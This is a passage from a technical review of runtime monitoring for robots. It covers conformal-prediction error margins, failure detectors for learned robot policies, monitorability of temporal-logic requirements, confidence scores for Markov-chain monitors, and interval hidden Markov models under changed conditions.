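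Suppose the vehicle forecasts its distance from the chain at its next three readings. All three true distances must lie within their margins with probability 95%, so Lindemann and colleagues split the allowed 5% chance of failure equally among the readings, about 1.7% each. With 99 calibration runs, the margin at each reading is then the largest forecast error for that reading in those runs.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
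|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast distance (m) | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Margin (m) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Worst case (m) | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Worst-case clearance over 2 m | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The indirect variant guarantees a clearance of 0.2 metres. The direct variant subtracts 0.5 metres from the smallest forecast clearance, 0.9 metres, and guarantees 0.4 metres. But the indirect variant also shows where the danger is, here at the third reading, where the forecast is least certain. A planner can use this information to change the route. For a requirement with several parts, the indirect variant shows which part the robot may violate.

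The number of calibration runs needed grows with the length of the forecast. Dividing a 5% error allowance evenly over 200 steps leaves 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 runs. Collecting that many is easy in a fast simulator but nearly impossible with a vehicle at sea. The direct variant needs 19 runs regardless of the forecast's length.

### An aircraft and a self-driving car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both variants on a detailed simulator of an F-16 fighter performing a maneuver to avoid hitting the ground. The starting speed, altitude and orientation varied at random. The monitor had to predict, 2.3 seconds into the run, whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds (200 time steps). They trained a recurrent neural network on 1,520 runs, calibrated on 5,680 and tested on 100, with a target of 95%.

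In the direct variant, the error stayed within the margin on 96 of the 100 test runs. Neither variant gave a positive bound to a run that then violated the requirement. The indirect variant's bounds were lower because, even with 5,680 calibration runs, its margin at each of the 200 steps is the largest error in the calibration set.

The second case is a simulated car in a long left turn, under two controllers. One had learned to steer by imitation, and the other used a safety function learned from expert demonstrations. The first requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 of the lane's center after the first ten seconds. The second was that whenever the car strayed by more than 1.25, it begin, within five seconds, a five-second stretch below 1.25. Each controller had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. With so few calibration runs, the indirect variant could have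 forecast only ten steps, and Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct variant.

| Controller | Requirement | Error within the margin | Positive bound, then a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | stay in lane | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Safety function | stay in lane | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation | return to center | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Safety function | return to center | 92 of 100 | 2 |

Coverage in 92 of the 100 runs is below the 95% target, but chance could explain the shortfall. If the true coverage is 95%, there is about a one in eight chance of eight or more misses in 100 runs.

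The last column may make the monitor look better than it is, because runs without a verdict cannot count as mistakes. A monitor that never reached a verdict would score zero everywhere. It would help to also report the share of safe runs that received a positive bound.

### What the 95% is an average of

The guarantee assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are independent draws from the same distribution. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behavior, gives the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, under which the order of the runs carries no information about their errors. In practice, the robot, its software, its sensors, the mix of surroundings and the robot's reaction to its own monitor must be the same as in the calibration runs. If the vehicle backs away from the chain after each missing verdict, and no vehicle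 did so in the calibration runs, its later forecasts concern a different kind of run. Some variants of conformal prediction widen the margin to allow for changed conditions, and *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a failure detector on deliberately altered scenes for the same purpose.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over many calibration sets, while a real vehicle usually uses a single set throughout. With 99 runs per set, about one set in twenty has, by chance, errors so small that the true coverage is below 91%. With 1,000 runs, about one set in twenty gives coverage below roughly 94%. Lindemann and colleagues also used one set for all their tests, and argue that this is fine if the set is large.

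The 95% is also an average over all missions, with or without a verdict. Suppose the monitor reports "satisfied" on one mission in five, and all the bad forecasts are among those missions. A quarter of the "satisfied" verdicts could then be wrong, even though coverage is still 95%. The paper's theorem gives a 95% probability of satisfaction whenever the bound is positive. Readers could easily mistake this for a guarantee about each "satisfied" verdict, although Lindemann and colleagues stress soon afterwards that the guarantee is marginal.

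The most common objection is that a good average can hide poor forecasts in one situation, such as the strong currents in the earlier example. The usual reply is to calibrate each group of situations separately. Suppose the shared margin of 0.5 metres splits into 0.3 in calm water and 1.1 in a current. A forecast clearance of 0.8 metres then guarantees at least 0.5 metres in calm water and gives no verdict in the current, which is what a careful operator would want. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) similarly seeks coverage for each class in programs that use temporal-logic formulas to classify signals.

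In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calibrated a failure monitor separately for ordinary and unusual conditions on a two-armed robot that folds a towel or wipes up a spill. The monitor raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold calibrated on successful runs. In some tests, the towel started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With thresholds from ordinary conditions, most of the scores they compared were less accurate in these tests, and some set off an alarm on nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds from successful runs in the same unusual conditions worked better. Xu and colleagues suspect that the robot moved slowly and jerkily even when it succeeded, which raised its scores.

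Calibrating each group of conditions separately takes many runs. Three strengths of current, three levels of visibility and three types of chain make 27 groups, which need at least 513 runs in total for 95% coverage in each. With this minimum of 19 runs per group, each margin equals the largest error in its group. The monitor must also identify the group before it makes the forecast. Coverage for every individual situation is impossible without further assumptions, because no two missions are exactly alike and a group of one has no past runs to calibrate on. Separate groups are still useful where engineers know beforehand which conditions make forecasts worse.

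### Failure detectors for learned policies

Conformal prediction has become a common tool for robots whose policy, the program that chooses their actions, is a large neural network. Some of these policies learn a task by imitating human demonstrations. Vision-language-action policies are more general. They take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup upright" and produce movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that they succeed up to 80–90% of the time on familiar tasks but 30–60% on new ones, so a robot that runs one needs a way to detect when it is failing.

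Most detectors from 2025 and 2026 use a small program to compute a failure score at every time step. Conformal prediction for whole curves then uses successful runs to set a threshold that changes over time, so that the score of a new successful run stays below it from start to finish with, say, 95% probability. This guarantee covers the whole run, whereas the margin in the method of Lindemann and colleagues holds only for a forecast made at one fixed moment.

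However, the guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Experiments are needed to determine how many failures a detector catches and how early.

Xu and colleagues train their scores on successful runs only, because failures are too varied to collect. Their best score measures how unlikely the current camera images and joint positions are, compared with those in successful demonstrations. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but a user has to choose a score beforehand and should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished. Their best score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with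 1.45 seconds for an older method that samples 256 possible action sequences.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe a method that raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain, meaning that the actions it samples are widely scattered. It requires both because an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. They tested the method on three simulated and two real tasks, calibrating on 50 successful runs per simulated task and only 10 per real task. The table compares three kinds of threshold. The alarm time is the share of the time limit that had passed when the alarm went off, averaged over the failures detected.

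| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarm time | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conformal, changes over time | 72% | 16% | 47% | yes |
| conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | yes |
| separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% | no |

The last threshold detects the most failures and detects them earliest, and Römer and colleagues use it for their main results. It doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over a whole run, because the small chance of one at each step adds up. In the tests, it stopped about one successful run in three. That may be acceptable if an alarm only calls a person over, but probably not if it aborts the task.

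The false alarm rates in the other two rows are also too high. Römer and colleagues averaged over targets from 1% to 10%, so the guaranteed maximum is 5.5%, but they measured 16% and 13%. This is probably because they deliberately changed the conditions in many test runs, for instance by altering the size of the blocks the robot had to stack. They also reused the training runs for calibration, which violates an assumption of the proof. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. With the third threshold, balanced accuracy was 96% for pushing a chair and 66% for sorting blocks.

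### New tasks and the moment of failure

A general-purpose policy constantly meets new tasks, so a detector that treats everything new as a failure would be useless for it. Gu and colleagues instead train a detector on the policy's internal signals from successful and failed runs, on the theory that failures look similar inside the network whatever the task. They measure the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. The better of their two versions averaged 78% on new tasks in simulation. On a real robot arm, it reached 87% on the tasks it had trained on, but only 64% on new ones.

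False alarms also exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. The guarantee on that rate assumes that calibration and test runs come from the same distribution, but Gu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to new ones.

In one popular simulator, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs are always the longest, and a detector that only measured elapsed time would appear perfect. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before comparing scores. Römer and colleagues also found that scores added up over a whole run distinguish failures mainly by run length, and so detect them late.

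With one policy, Gu and colleagues' detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. They call this forecasting, and it would give an operator plenty of warning. But the robot has hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflects how hard the task or the starting position is. The score can help an operator decide whether to start, but it gives little information about how the run is going.

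*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the training labels. Gu and colleagues label every moment of a failed run as a failure, including those before anything went wrong. Ma and colleagues had people mark the moment when the robot first clearly went off course. To save labor, they first trained the detector on signs of trouble that could be detected automatically, such as frozen or erratic movements, and then had people label only the 15% of runs where its predictions were least certain. The table gives the probability that the better version of each detector ranks a pair correctly on new tasks.

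| Policy | Runs: Gu and colleagues | Runs: Ma and colleagues | Moments: Gu and colleagues | Moments: Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 68% | 82% | 77% | 91% |
| π0-FAST | 73% | 83% | 82% | 86% |
| OpenVLA | 57% | 56% | 68% | 67% |

Better labels helped a lot with two of the policies but didn't help with OpenVLA, where both detectors were barely better than guessing on whole runs. Gu and colleagues had reached 73% with OpenVLA on new tasks in their own tests, but they had trained on seven tasks, while Ma and colleagues trained on three. The variety of the training tasks may therefore matter as much as the labels.

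At its most accurate threshold, the detector of Ma and colleagues raised the alarm, on average, before the moment people had marked. This is encouraging, but a few very early alarms could offset many late ones in the average. An alarm raised while the robot is still doing well may also be a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later.

### Stated requirements and unusual behavior

None of these detectors checks the kind of requirement that a temporal-logic formula expresses. The scores from Xu et al. and Römer et al. measure how unusual the scene or the actions are. Those from Gu et al. and Ma et al. measure resemblance to past failures, meaning runs in which the robot did not complete its task. *OGAM* (2026) compares the objects the policy attends to with those in a successful reference run, and aims for at most 5% false stops. All of these detectors could miss a robot that put the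 cup upright but passed too close to someone's hand.

Wan and colleagues make the same distinction, listing the method of Lindemann and colleagues among those whose claims are about safety or constraints, and the detector of Gu and colleagues among those whose claims are about the policy. They also describe SafeManip, which checks temporal-logic safety rules for robots that handle objects. It works on recorded simulations, where the program can read the exact position of every object, but a real robot would have to estimate those positions from its cameras.

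The simulated car example shows that a monitor can check a stated requirement on a controller learned by imitation, as long as the requirement concerns something measurable. The car's distance from the center of its lane was known at every moment. For a towel-folding robot, someone would first have to build a program to measure how straight the fold is, and the error margin would also have to account for that program's errors.

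## How much a single unfinished run can establish

A monitor based on conformal prediction may report "satisfied" two seconds before a maneuver ends, when the aircraft could still drop below its altitude limit. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should give a verdict that early. The classical rule is to withhold the verdict until no later event can change it. Others accept an earlier verdict if the monitor also reports how strong its evidence is.

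### When every continuation must agree

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart state the classical rule in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, under which the verdict stays "undecided" until every possible continuation of the trace would give the same result. Suppose an underwater vehicle must not switch on its water jet before it completes a self-test. If the jet starts first, the verdict is "violated", whatever happens afterward. If the self-test finishes first, the verdict is "satisfied". Until one of these happens, both remain possible and the verdict is "undecided". Bauer and colleagues consider this third verdict essential because, with only two, an operator could not distinguish a vehicle that can no longer break the rule from one that hasn't broken it yet.

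Their program turns a formula into a small state machine that reports a verdict at the first reading that makes it certain. For some formulas, no reading ever does. Suppose the vehicle requests permission from a surface station before each cleaning job, and the formula requires that every request eventually gets an answer. Even if the station has answered all 1,000 requests so far, it could leave the next one unanswered for ever, which would violate the formula. A month of silence doesn't settle the verdict either, because the station could still reply tomorrow and answer every later request, which would satisfy the formula. Every finite trace can continue in either way, so the verdict stays "undecided" for ever.

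Such formulas are common. Bauer and colleagues tried their program on 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications. For 43 of them, the state machine had a single state, which always outputs "undecided". (A later passage in the article gives the number as 44.)

A deadline often solves the problem. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a limit of 745 milliseconds for answering every request. The monitor can then report "violated" as soon as one answer takes 746 milliseconds. It can't report "satisfied" while more requests may come, but it can at the end of a fixed-length mission. A deadline also changes the requirement, though. If the vehicle must return to its dock after every low-battery warning, the time it needs depends on the distance and the current, so a single deadline may be too strict for one trip and too loose for another.

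### One mission and a 95% requirement

Each of these verdicts applies only to this run, so even a conclusive one may provide almost no information about whether the system meets a probabilistic requirement.

No single mission can refute a requirement that a robot avoid damage on at least 95% of missions, but each one provides weak evidence. Damage is four times as likely for a robot that avoids it 80% of the time as for one that avoids it 95% of the time, while a mission without damage is only 1.19 times as likely for the more reliable robot.

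A single mission can still test a requirement many times. Suppose the vehicle must find each chain on its sonar with 95% reliability, and it fails on 10 of 40 arrivals during one mission. If the arrivals are independent, a vehicle that just meets the requirement would do this badly in about one of 50,000 such missions. The failures are therefore strong evidence that the vehicle violates the requirement, though not proof, and the sequential tests described earlier could have raised an alarm well before the 40th arrival. This evidence concerns only the sonar's success rate per arrival, not the share of missions that end in damage.

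The evidence from a single run depends on how often the run repeats the uncertain event, and a longer run does not always repeat it more often. Suppose a ballast valve jams at launch on 5% of missions with one design and on 10% with another, and the two designs are otherwise identical. A jammed valve doubles the odds in favor of the second design, and nothing that happens in the following months adds to this evidence. Kiefer and Sistla study this problem in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) for pairs of known models with hidden states. An observer with many runs can distinguish any two models that produce observations with different probabilities, but for some of these pairs a single run is not enough, however long it lasts. They provide an efficient algorithm that determines whether one run can be enough. When it can, the probability of error falls exponentially with the number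 of observations.

The most direct way to estimate the probability that a system satisfies a formula is to restart it many times and count the monitor's verdicts, as Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues propose in *On Probabilistic Monitorability*. If a monitor that follows the classical rule reports "satisfied" on 60 of 100 missions, "violated" on 5 and "undecided" on 35, then between 60% and 95% of these missions satisfy the formula. "Undecided" verdicts therefore limit what engineers can learn about the system as well as about each run, and sampling error widens the range further.

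### Why tolerating errors is not enough

Aceto and colleagues prove that allowing a monitor a small probability of error does not help it avoid "undecided" if the guarantee must hold for every possible Markov chain. Suppose the monitor reports "satisfied" after some finite trace, although one continuation violates the formula. There is a Markov chain that produces this trace and this continuation with probability 1. The monitor is always wrong on that chain, so no error allowance below 100% is enough.

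To give more verdicts, a monitor therefore needs randomness of its own or some information about the system. This is the main point of disagreement. Bauer and colleagues assume nothing about the system, so "undecided" is often the only correct answer. Anyone who wants a verdict on an undecided trace has to justify an assumption.

### A verdict from the chain seen so far

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, by Vincent Fischer of the Technical University of Munich, assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states and that the monitor can observe the state itself. The monitor needs no information about the chain's size or structure. It uses an idea from *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020): a monitor can get a lot of information by detecting when the system returns to an earlier state.

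After each new state, the monitor does the following:

1. It builds a Markov chain from the states and transitions in the trace. The probability of each transition is its share of the observed departures from that state. Of all Markov chains, this one is the most likely to have produced the trace.
2. It finds the group of states that a run of this chain would eventually never leave. The run would visit every state in the group again and again, so it would satisfy the formula with probability either 1 or 0. The monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated" accordingly. If the latest state is new, no such group exists yet, and the verdict is usually "undecided".
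3. It computes a confidence score by comparing this chain with rival chains in which the verdict could be wrong.

(Strictly, the monitor tracks pairs of a system state and a state of the requirement, as Wilcox's does. In the next example, this makes no difference.)

In one of the paper's examples, the system has states named a to g, and from some moment on it must visit only b, d, e and f. The trace so far is

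a a a a a b d e e d e e d e e.

Under the classical rule the verdict is "undecided", because the system could always return to a. Fischer's monitor builds this chain:

| State | Departures | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | a (4/5), b (1/5) |
| b | 1 | d |
| d | 3 | e |
| e | 5 | e (3/5), d (2/5) |

A run of this chain ends up in d and e and stays there. The requirement permits both states, so the verdict is "satisfied".

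The verdict would be wrong if the real system had an exit from d or e that it has not yet taken. To limit how rare such an exit can be, the monitor needs a lower bound on the system's transition probabilities, called p_min. Let p_min be 0.1. The exit is easiest to overlook at d, which the system has left only three times. The probability of missing it there three times in a row is at most 0.9³, or 0.73. The trace is therefore at least 1/0.73, or 1.37, times as likely under the monitor's chain as under any rival. This ratio is the confidence score. In general, the score is

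(1 / (1 − p_min))^m,

where m is the smallest number of departures from any state in the final group.

A score of 1.37 is hardly better than no evidence. To reach 100, the system must leave each of the two states at least 44 times, or 459 times if p_min is 1% and 4,603 times if it is 0.1%. These numbers are the same as in the earlier test that accepts a system after an unbroken run of successes, because every departure that does not reveal an exit counts as a success.

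The score matters because a verdict can change as the run continues. After another trace from the paper, a a a b c a a b, the monitor reports "violated" because the observed loop includes the forbidden states a and c. But the same system can go from b to d and then stay in d and e forever, as it did in the earlier trace, which would change the verdict to "satisfied". With p_min at 0.1, the score for "violated" is only 1.11.

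### What the proof promises

Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict is correct from some moment on and the confidence score then grows without limit, but the proof does not establish when that moment comes. Esparza and colleagues describe a family of chains in which a run needs at least 2ⁿ steps on average to reach its final group, where n grows with the number of states. When n is 20, that is more than a million steps. An operator cannot tell from the verdict alone whether it is final.

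The score is also not the probability that the verdict is correct. Fischer deliberately avoids such a probability because it would require a distribution over all the systems that might be under observation, and engineers design systems rather than drawing them at random. This is a fair reason, but the score is hard for an operator to act on. If the operator had considered a hidden exit ten times as likely as no hidden exit, a score of 100 would leave odds of only about ten to one in favor of the verdict.

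High scores can also arise by chance. Suppose a robot works in phases, each with a single exit that it takes with probability 0.1 each time it reaches the right state. In each phase, it has about a 1% chance of not taking the exit the first 44 times. If it also visits every other state in the phase at least 44 times, the score passes 100. Over 100 such phases, the chance that this happens at least once is about 62%. Esparza and colleagues require more evidence with each new group of states in one of their monitors, which restarts a system when a run looks bad. Fischer's score has no such correction, so a robot that acts whenever the score passes a fixed threshold will sometimes act on a wrong verdict.

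The paper's only experiment uses the monitor to estimate, from repeated runs, the probability that a run satisfies the formula. On an artificial chain where this probability is about 58%, Fischer compared two ways of allocating a fixed number of steps. One divided the steps equally among 100 runs. The other stopped each run when its score reached 100 and used the saved steps for later runs. Stopping by score approached the correct value much faster when the final group of states was small. When the group was large, each run needed so many steps that the monitor could examine only a few, and the estimate became less accurate.

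### Error rates over many runs

Gondi, Patel and Sistla took a different approach to formulas that no finite trace can settle. According to Fischer, their monitors give only a yes-or-no verdict, but with a guaranteed probability of returning "true" on runs that satisfy the formula. CPS-VO's *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of a related research project, describes two accuracy measures for such monitors, one for false alarms and one for missed alarms.

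One technique is to raise an alarm after a timeout and to lengthen the timeout as the run goes on. Suppose a working surface station answers an open request with probability 1/2 in each minute. With a fixed timeout of ten minutes, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,024 per request, and over 3,000 requests it grows to about 95%. If the monitor instead waits 10 minutes for the first answer, 11 for the second, 12 for the third and so on, the chances add up to

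1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512.

The chance of a false alarm is then below 0.2% over the whole run, however long it lasts. The monitor also catches every violation, because a request that never gets an answer eventually exceeds any timeout.

These guarantees are strong, but they do not give the probability that a particular alarm is right. If the station fails for good on one run in 1,000, there are about two false alarms for every real one. The timeouts also depend on knowing how quickly a working station answers. Esparza and colleagues point out that without any information about a system whose states are hidden, no monitor for a requirement such as "the vehicle surfaces again and again" can both reject every bad run with certainty and give good runs some chance of acceptance.

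An engineer choosing alarm settings for a fleet needs such error rates, but an operator deciding what to do with one vehicle would prefer a score for the current trace, if she can trust the score's assumptions.

### Visible states on a physical robot

Those assumptions are hard to satisfy at sea. Suppose the vehicle patrols between two chains and the monitor records only "at chain 1" and "at chain 2". With p_min at 0.1, the score passes 100 after 44 departures from each chain, and the verdict is that the vehicle will keep visiting both for ever, but the battery runs out on the 60th round. Bauer and colleagues warned of this mistake. Observations usually cover only some of a system's variables, so seeing the same observation twice does not show that the loop can continue for ever.

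Adding the battery level to the state creates the opposite problem. If the level falls with every move, no state recurs before the vehicle recharges, and the monitor reports "undecided" throughout. Exact positions and speeds cause the same problem. Engineers can round them, but then two moments with the same rounded state may have different futures, and the rounded states no longer form a Markov chain. Fischer leaves partly visible states to future work.

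The lower bound p_min is just as difficult to choose. For a fault with a probability of one in a million per step, reaching a score of 100 takes about 4.6 million departures from every state in the group, or 53 days at one departure per second from each state. A higher p_min makes the score rise faster but can make it meaningless. If the true probability of an exit is 0.001 and the engineer enters 0.1, the monitor reports a score of 103 after 44 departures, when the correct ratio is at most 1.05.

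The method is better suited to the robot's software, such as a task planner or a communication protocol with a modest number of modes. A test program can record the complete state of such software, restart it at will, and read the smallest transition probability from its design. For requirements on the vehicle's motion, battery or distance from a chain, a deadline usually works better, because the monitor can then report a violation with certainty if its sensors are accurate.

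## Whether to trust a model or recorded runs, and what happens when conditions change

A monitor's verdict on an unfinished run depends on an assumption about the rest of the run. A model-based monitor relies on its Markov model describing the robot correctly, while a data-based monitor, such as one that uses conformal prediction, relies on the new run resembling the recorded ones. Researchers disagree about which assumption is safer.

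Either assumption can fail without warning. Suppose engineers prepare both kinds of monitor in summer for the underwater vehicle, and the currents are stronger in autumn. The model's probability that the vehicle drifts toward a chain is then too low, so its risk estimates are too low as well. The conformal monitor takes its error margin from summer forecasts, so the margin is too narrow.

The argument for a model is that it contains what engineers already know about how the robot works and can combine conditions that were never recorded together. If the recorded runs include murky water only in calm weather and strong currents only in clear water, a model that represents both can still estimate the risk of a strong current in murky water. A conformal monitor has no past runs for that case. Skurka and colleagues add that methods without a model need a lot of data and tend to be inaccurate,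 because they learn only from what the sensors show.

The argument for recorded runs is that nobody has to list the robot's states or guess how it moves between them. The recorded errors include the effects of things the engineers never thought of, as long as these things happened while they were recording. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, allow the robot's runs to come from any unknown distribution. (Their first author is Yiqi Zhao. Xingyu Zhao led the wind-farm study.)

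Monitors based on a model and monitors based on recorded runs often both depend on a simulator. Skurka and colleagues learn their model from simulated runs, and Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues give the example of a monitor calibrated in a simulator and used on a real robot. If the simulated water is calmer than the real water, both monitors will overestimate the chance that the robot meets its requirements.

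### A hidden Markov model with ranges

Skurka and colleagues try to keep the advantages of a model without relying on exact probabilities. They use an interval hidden Markov model, which gives a range for each transition probability and for the probability of starting in each state. It represents all the ordinary hidden Markov models whose probabilities lie within those ranges. For each trace, the monitor reports the highest risk under any of these models.

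In the earlier landing example, the maintenance vehicle moved onto the runway with probability 1/2, and the risk after the camera's first report was 0.21. If the engineers know only that the vehicle moves onto the runway with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the belief that it is on the runway lies between 60% and 77%. The risk is then between 0.19 and 0.24, and the monitor reports the upper bound, 0.24.

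Skurka and colleagues judge such a monitor by comparing it with an ideal one, which uses the true probabilities to report the average risk given the trace. Even the ideal monitor misses some dangers, because the trace does not fully reveal the state. The researchers call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. The interval monitor is certain to be cautious if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, because the true model is then one of those it covers. The aim is a cautious monitor whose reported risk is as close as possible to the ideal monitor's.

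To find the highest risk, the program treats picking a value from each range as a choice in a Markov decision process, so it can use the unrolling method of Junges and colleagues.

### Learning the ranges

The engineers supply the list of states and the possible transitions, for example from the laws of motion. The learner then starts with a very wide range for each transition, such as 0.01 to 0.99, and gives it a weight in imaginary observations. If the robot visits a state N times in the simulator and makes a certain transition k times, each end of that transition's range changes from its old value e to

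(w × e + k) / (w + N),

where w is the weight. With a weight of 10 and 20 visits, 10 of which lead onto the runway, the range shrinks to 0.34–0.66. The weight then grows by the number of visits. The learner actually keeps a low and a high weight, and uses the low one when the new data contradict the present ranges, so that the ranges change faster.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but a range learned from finite data can miss the true probability. In the example, after 1,000 visits in one batch, 500 of them leading onto the runway, the range is 0.495–0.505. Chance alone makes the observed share vary by about 0.016 in either direction, so if the true probability is 0.5, a range this narrow will contain it less than a quarter of the time. The proof that the monitor is cautious therefore doesn't guarantee caution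 when the model is learned from finite data, and evidence that the monitor is cautious in that case has to come from experiments.

### Sampling where the model is weak

Ordinary simulation spends most of its time in common states. Their ranges quickly become narrow, while those of rare states stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore steer the sampling:

1. They generate a set of traces and compute the lowest and highest risk that the current model allows for each.
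2. If the average gap between the two is below a chosen threshold, learning stops.
3. Otherwise, they take the traces with large gaps and cut each one off at several points.
4. For each cut, they pick a state that the system could be in at that point, start the simulator there, and use the new runs to update the ranges.
5. They test the model again on the traces that still have large gaps, together with new ones.

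A variant first checks whether the gap comes from uncertainty about the present state or about the risk ahead, and samples accordingly. It was only slightly better. Both versions need a simulator that can start in any state, because engineers could not practically put a real airplane and maintenance vehicle into a chosen dangerous position thousands of times.

In a problem where one robot must avoid another and the learner could not observe some of the state variables, steering produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states. But steering made little difference in a small version of the landing problem.

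### Missed dangers and false alarms

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on six simulated problems:

| Problem | States | Readings per trace | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders (a simple check) | 101 | 15 | 5 |
| Avoiding another robot, small | 1,001 | 10 | 20 |
| Avoiding another robot, larger | 2,161 | 12 | 20 |
| Landing, small | 1,170 | 15 | 25 |
| Landing, large | 10,760 | 125 | 35 |
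| Landing, large, with a more complex sensor | 21,520 | 125 | 35 |

For four of these, they also made a "coarse" version that hides part of the state from the learner. They repeated each experiment ten times and usually tested on 500 traces.

Skurka and colleagues compared the interval monitor with two methods that have no model: a regression that predicts the risk directly from the readings, and a conformal monitor that uses a neural network to estimate the state. Both received the largest number of samples the steered learner had used. An alarm threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so they compared missed dangers and false alarms over the whole range.

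Leaving aside the largest problems, the interval monitor missed fewer dangers than the ideal monitor at every threshold, except in the coarse version of snakes and ladders. It can miss fewer because it overstates the risk and so raises more alarms, but its false alarms stayed close to those of the ideal monitor. The regression did not reproduce the ideal monitor's behavior well, and in coarse snakes and ladders it missed far more dangers than the interval monitor. The conformal monitor was very inaccurate.

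These results are weaker evidence against recorded runs than they appear. The conformal monitor was designed for deterministic systems, in which the present state fixes the future, but all the test problems have random dynamics. Skurka and colleagues attribute the monitor's poor accuracy to this mismatch. The interval learner also received the correct states and transitions, which the other two methods lacked. The comparison therefore mainly shows that correct knowledge of a system's structure is valuable. The coarse versions are a better test because they remove some of this knowledge, and one of them produced the interval monitor's only clear failure on the smaller problems.

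A comparison with an ordinary hidden Markov model is fairer, because both models had the same states. The ordinary model set each transition's probability to its observed relative frequency. In the small robot-avoidance problem, it underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, as expected, since single estimates are about as likely to be too low as too high. The interval model almost never underestimated the risk.

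Most of the underestimates were slight, but they can be large in rarely visited states. To show this, Skurka and colleagues built an artificial model with 15 sections that are increasingly hard to reach. The ordinary model had few samples from some sections and rated some high-risk traces as low-risk. The interval model still had wide ranges there and overestimated the risk instead. In coarse snakes and ladders, both models underestimated the risk on many traces, but the interval model did so less often.

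### Speed and the largest problems

Caution costs computing time. Skurka and colleagues give these times for the larger robot-avoidance problem, with traces of 12 readings:

| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval hidden Markov model, with steering | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal monitor | 345 s | 1.6 ms |

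The conformal monitor ran on a graphics processor, and the others ran on a 16-core server. At 20 milliseconds per update, the interval monitor could update 50 times per second on that server, which is fast enough for many robots. But a robot's own computer is usually slower, and the unrolled model grows with every reading.

The method did not scale well to the largest problems. Every monitor was far from the ideal one on the large landing problem and on the coarse version of the problem with the more complex sensor, though the interval monitor still erred on the safe side. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that the data contained too few dangerous runs. The method did not finish the full version of the largest problem within 12 hours.

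All the data came from simulations, and the test traces came from the same systems as the training data, so the study does not show what happens to the interval monitor when the robot's surroundings change after learning. The monitor's probability ranges allow for small samples, but a change in the surroundings can move a probability outside them.

### A wider margin for changed conditions

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues address this problem for conformal prediction by assuming that the new conditions differ from the old ones by at most a known amount. One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions. Suppose 25% of the calibration runs took place in strong currents, and 28% of future missions will. If nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.03.

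A shift of 0.03 can raise the probability of a large forecast error by at most three percentage points. To keep 95% coverage in the new conditions, the monitor therefore needs a margin that would have given 98% in the old ones. With k calibration runs, an allowed failure probability δ and a shift of at most ε, the margin is the error at position

(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε),

rounded up. For 99 runs and 95% coverage, a shift of 0.03 changes the margin from the 95th smallest error to the 98th. In the earlier example, the 95th error was 0.5 metres, so a forecast clearance of 0.8 metres was enough for a verdict of "satisfied". If the 98th error is 0.9 metres, the same forecast gives no verdict.

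The method quickly reaches its limit as the shift grows:

| Largest shift assumed | Margin with 99 runs | Fewest runs for a finite margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest error | 19 |
| 0.03 | 98th smallest error | 49 |
| 0.04 | largest error | 99 |
| 0.045 | infinite | 199 |
| 0.05 or more | infinite | no number is enough |

The last row follows from the definition. If the shift can be as large as the allowed failure probability, all the permitted failures could come from a situation that never occurred in the calibration runs, and no amount of data from those runs can show how large the errors would be in it.

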